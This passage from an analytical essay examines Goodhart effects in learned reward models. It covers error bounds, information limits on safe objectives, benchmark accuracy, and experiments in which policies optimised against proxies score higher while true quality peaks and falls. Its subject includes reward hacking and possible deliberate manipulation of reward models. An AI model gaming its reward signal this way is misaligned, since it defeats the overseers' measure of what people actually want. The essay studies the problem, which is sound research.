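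In the form V = U + εh, the small number ε is β, and h is the difference between long-run value and reward. The large constant is the range of h across states, about 990, which is a hundred times the best average reward. A 1.1% share of 990 is about 11. Curvature can't make the loss second-order here, because the best policy is at a corner, not a smooth peak.

The required β is roughly p + 1/M, so it can be arbitrarily small if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The proof uses stricter conditions than necessary. For β = 0.01, it requires p below 0.0033 and M above 90,000, but with p = 0.003, any M above about 144 is enough.

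There is also reason to expect this kind of error, because developers often train a reward model on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. If they also consider what is likely to happen next, the method treats the later rewards they expect as rewards earned within the clip. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and choices between two single steps from the same state, the method learns the long-run value alone, so β is 1. At p = 0.01, the system then gets stuck for any M above about 1.01.

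A 2018 experiment fits this account. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung. Still, the theorem about small β covers only the three-state example, and the paper concedes that its exact definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real systems.

The paper's word "severe" also needs care. Remaining in the ordinary state earns 0, so of the 10.8 per step that the misaligned system loses, 9.8 is benefit it fails to deliver and only 1 is harm. In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argue that a loss measured from the best possible outcome can't distinguish a disappointing system from a disastrous one. They propose two other reference points. Baseline value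 is the value of the world if nobody deploys the system. Orthogonal value is the value of a world whose course is unrelated to what people want, such as a *Minecraft* landscape in which every block is random. They measure a catastrophe by how far the system moves the world from baseline value towards orthogonal value.

In the worked example, a position on a grid represents the state of the world. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the progress they would make without AI. Orthogonal value is 0, so a system that achieves 3.9 has undone half of what people had to lose. By this standard, a bound on welfare loss rules out harm only if it is smaller than the gap between the best outcome and the baseline.

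### How much would people have to specify?

A natural response to all these examples is to fix each fault as it appears. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that there are too many possible faults for this to work. They consider an objective that scores outcomes, a very capable system that maximises it, and a threshold of value below which the result counts as a catastrophe. They then prove a lower limit on how much information about people's true preferences a safe objective must contain:

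bits ≥ D/a.

Here a is the chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold is above what the system would achieve with an objective unrelated to human preferences. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the threshold is 0.5, and the unrelated objective achieves about 0.01 after a small allowance for its variability, D is 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the objective must contain at least 2.3 billion bits about what people want, and a person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit.

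The number a matters so much because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Describing one good outcome isn't enough if the system probably can't reach it, so the objective has to list many alternatives.

But the theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A true objective like that has no slope or curvature anywhere, so the second-order argument doesn't apply to it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. They extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The limit can then be much lower, although they argue that it would remain enormous for an AI system that writes and runs software.

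They also prove that weaker optimisation can make a poor objective useful. Under a mild condition, some objective does better than an uninformed policy however few bits the designers can supply to specify it, as long as a penalty keeps the system close enough to such a policy. The theorem shows that a suitable strength of optimisation exists but does not give its value. How much information a safe objective needs in practice depends on how well a system can judge new outcomes from the ones people have already rated, which the assumption of independence fixes in advance.

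## What do measurements of learned reward models show?

Developers often can't write down what makes an answer good, so they train a reward model to judge answers for them. People look at pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one in each pair. The developers then fit a neural network that gives every answer a score r, usually with the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

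A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a lead of two points to 88%.

The score then becomes the objective for another model, called the policy, which writes the answers. The score is the proxy V, and U is what people really want from the answers. One way to optimise the score is best-of-n sampling, which has the policy write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

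### How often do reward models agree with people?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model averaged 84.1%. It did best at spotting off-topic answers (98.4%) and worst at checking precise instructions (66.3%), such as a ban on the letter u.

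Matching the choices of ordinary users is harder. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human choices on 891 pairs of answers, all with a clear human favourite. The proprietary model matched the human choice on 72% to 88% of pairs, depending on the subject, and the public one on 57% to 71%. Guessing would match 50%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well models predict what a particular user wants, and even the best model scored below 76% in every subject.

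A reward model's accuracy predicts how useful it is for best-of-n sampling much better than it predicts the results of RLHF. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers, the quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. In RLHF, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some top scorers did badly because their developers had built them from a different starting model than the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one.

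### Two reward models with the same accuracy

The bounds for finite errors require a limit on the error that holds at every answer the optimiser might choose. A reward model's error rate is an average over the pairs in the test, so being wrong on 16% of them does not mean that ε = 0.16. The rate also counts wrong choices without measuring how much worse they are than the right ones.

A formula from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, shows how much the location of the errors matters. Let an answer's true value be its rank among the answers that the untrained policy would give, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward model puts the same answers in a different order, and t(u) is the true rank of the answer it places at u. If training multiplies the probability of that answer by e^(bu), up to a common factor, the trained policy's average true rank is

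∫ t(u)e^(bu) du / ∫ e^(bu) du,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A larger b means harder optimisation. Now compare a perfect reward model with two faulty ones. One reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, and the other reverses the best half. Both are right about 75% of random pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | True rank at b = 4.5 | True rank at b = 20 | Limit as b grows |
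|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Worst half reversed | 75% | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Best half reversed | 75% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

The untrained policy's average rank is 0.5. When the best half is reversed, light optimisation helps, but harder optimisation removes the whole gain. The same error rate does almost no harm when the worst half is reversed instead.

Replacing εB with the error rate in the height bound can also give a false limit. If a reward model reverses the order of only the top 10% of answers, it misorders about 1% of pairs. Using 0.01 for εB would limit the loss to 0.02, but the actual loss approaches 0.1.

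Real reward models may well be least accurate on the best answers. Zhang and colleagues compared automatic scoring with the judgement of GPT-4.1, which stood in for the true objective. The two agreed on 66% of pairs of answers from a weak policy but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties were counted as wrong, so 40% is not necessarily worse than guessing. Refining the scoring criteria by comparing excellent answers raised agreement on the stronger policy's pairs to as much as 49%, and policies trained with the refined criteria kept improving for longer.

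### The rise and fall of true reward

Studying how these errors affect optimisation requires measuring true reward repeatedly along the way, which would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and measured the results with the gold model.

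They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its new distribution of answers and its original one. For best-of-n sampling, this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

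The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The proxy's score keeps rising in both cases.

The harm in the first curve, βd², is second order in the distance moved, d, but it eventually cancels the entire gain because nothing keeps d small. These curves don't directly test the ε² formula, because d is the distance from the original policy, not from the best possible one. They also don't measure the full welfare loss, since the best possible policy might be far better than any policy on the curves.

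If the errors were independent of true reward and both followed bell curves, true reward would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly, as in the earlier example with a million options. The decline suggests that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring length after it stops helping.

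At the turning point, the true reward is flat while the proxy score rises, so any further rise in the proxy score is error. Past that point the true reward falls, so the error grows faster than the proxy score. The relevant ε therefore depends on the answers the policy currently gives as well as on the reward model, and a measurement from the start of training can be far too low by the end.

### What later experiments found

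The same pattern appears with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, with rewards from a cheap language model that marked answers against rubrics, or checklists. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. The gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

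The decline can start much earlier. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that accuracy in a legal reasoning experiment fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run. That test had only 84 questions, but on a larger set of 320, accuracy was 43 percentage points lower after training than before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way.

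Grading more accurately doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges using a medical rubric preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. This is another case of an omitted attribute, and checking each rubric item more carefully could not have revealed it.

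Some of the evidence is more reassuring. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of optimisation. Between rounds, they collected new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrained the reward model. In the first round, true reward collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. In later rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting from the original policy each time. A little over-optimisation remained after four rounds, and most methods gained little after the third. The models were small (the policy had 410 million parameters), and a larger model replaced human judges. Still, the improvement makes sense, because the new comparisons cover the answers the optimiser has just reached.

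*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise steadily, fall immediately, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers it scores highly.

In a mathematical model from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), optimising a proxy harder can't lower the expected true reward if the proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward, given all the comparisons so far. An answer that nobody has compared with another gets the overall average, so optimisation doesn't favour it. For every policy, the expected true reward then equals the expected proxy reward, even if the proxy is badly wrong about most individual answers. This result requires correct assumptions about how true rewards are distributed, which ordinary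 reward models don't include.

Even this ideal proxy can't produce unlimited gains. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of true reward and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

With p = 1 and no limit on K, the gain is at most 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and at most 5.4σ for a million, which is only 38% higher.

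They also repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), even after they added enough random noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted about as well as its square root, so the evidence supports slow growth more strongly than it supports that exact formula.

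### Does the safe margin shrink as AI improves?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot can vary each attribute freely within its resources, so it drives those omitted from its objective to their minimum. One reply is that real systems can't do this easily, because the things people value tend to occur together in easily reached outcomes. A website that makes its articles more accurate will probably also make its readers better informed, even if its objective mentions only accuracy. Separating one valued thing from the others takes skill, and it takes more skill when there are more of them.

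If that is right, each level of capability has a margin of error within which optimising the proxy still gives people roughly what they want. The margin shrinks as systems learn to separate things that used to occur together. But more capable systems may be better at learning what people value, so the outcome depends on whether the error in the objective shrinks faster than the margin.

The height bound, 2εB, makes part of this precise, because it can only weaken as a system gains options. If people will tolerate a loss of up to ℓ, the bound guarantees that the loss is tolerable whenever ε ≤ ℓ/(2B). For ℓ = 1, if new abilities raise B from 10 to 1,000, the largest error covered by the guarantee falls from 0.05 to 0.0005. The largest error that is actually tolerable might not shrink, since a new option may be good by both standards.

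The experiments support the view that more optimisation makes a given error more harmful. A reward model that was good enough to improve the medical policy for 240 steps was not good enough for 600. The experiments don't show that bigger policies have a smaller margin. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the late gap between the two judges was smaller for bigger policies, falling from 50 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 40 at 8 billion in medicine, and from 48 to 37 in science.

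These tests cover a narrow range of sizes, though, and results for a policy that writes better answers may not apply to one that finds entirely new kinds of answer. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who found sudden transitions in some other environments.

Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow only in proportion to ln(pM), which suggests that more comparisons of the same kind will not widen the margin quickly. In best-of-n sampling, K is close to ln n − 1, so using ten times as many candidates requires about ten times as many comparisons. Reinforcement learning could require many more. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, K grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If the same recommendation applied to reinforcement learning, doubling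 the steps would require raising pM to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion.

But the theorem assumes that people choose the pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the new pairs came from the policy that had just exploited the old reward model. Learning from such pairs is probably much more efficient. The source of the feedback may therefore matter more than the amount in determining whether value learning can keep up.

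### Can anyone find the turning point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* notes that a trained system never matches its developers' intent exactly, because data, computing power and the written objective are all imperfect. The paper argues that nobody can calculate whether this mismatch is extreme enough, compared with the true goal, to cause strong Goodhart, or where further optimisation becomes harmful, because nobody can write the true goal down as a formula. It considers harm under continued optimisation a plausible default and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

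The claim about the turning point is too strong if taken literally. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted gold reward up to n = 60,000. They could also predict the height of the peak for reward models of different sizes. Such predictions require a way to measure true reward at enough points along the curve, but not a formula for the true goal.

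In the experiments, a gold model easily supplied those measurements. Outside the laboratory, developers would need reliable human judgements, and strong AI judges are an uncertain substitute, as the medical rubric showed. Developers cannot tell from the proxy score that true performance has peaked, because the score keeps rising afterwards. Past runs are also a poor guide to when the peak will come, since one policy peaks around step 240 and another is already getting worse by step 45. The paper is therefore right about a system whose true performance nobody can measure, or whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

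The evidence that harm is the default is mixed. True reward eventually fell in most of these experiments, but retraining on new comparisons made the fall much milder. The argument that the mismatch will probably be more extreme than the goal is based on the many ways an objective can go wrong. None of these experiments measured how extreme the mismatch becomes in a general-purpose system.

As one limit on optimisation, the paper proposes stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. Stopping near step 240 would have prevented the medical policy's decline. But choosing a margin requires at least a rough estimate of the turning point, so the proposal can work only where the claim that nobody can locate that point is partly wrong.
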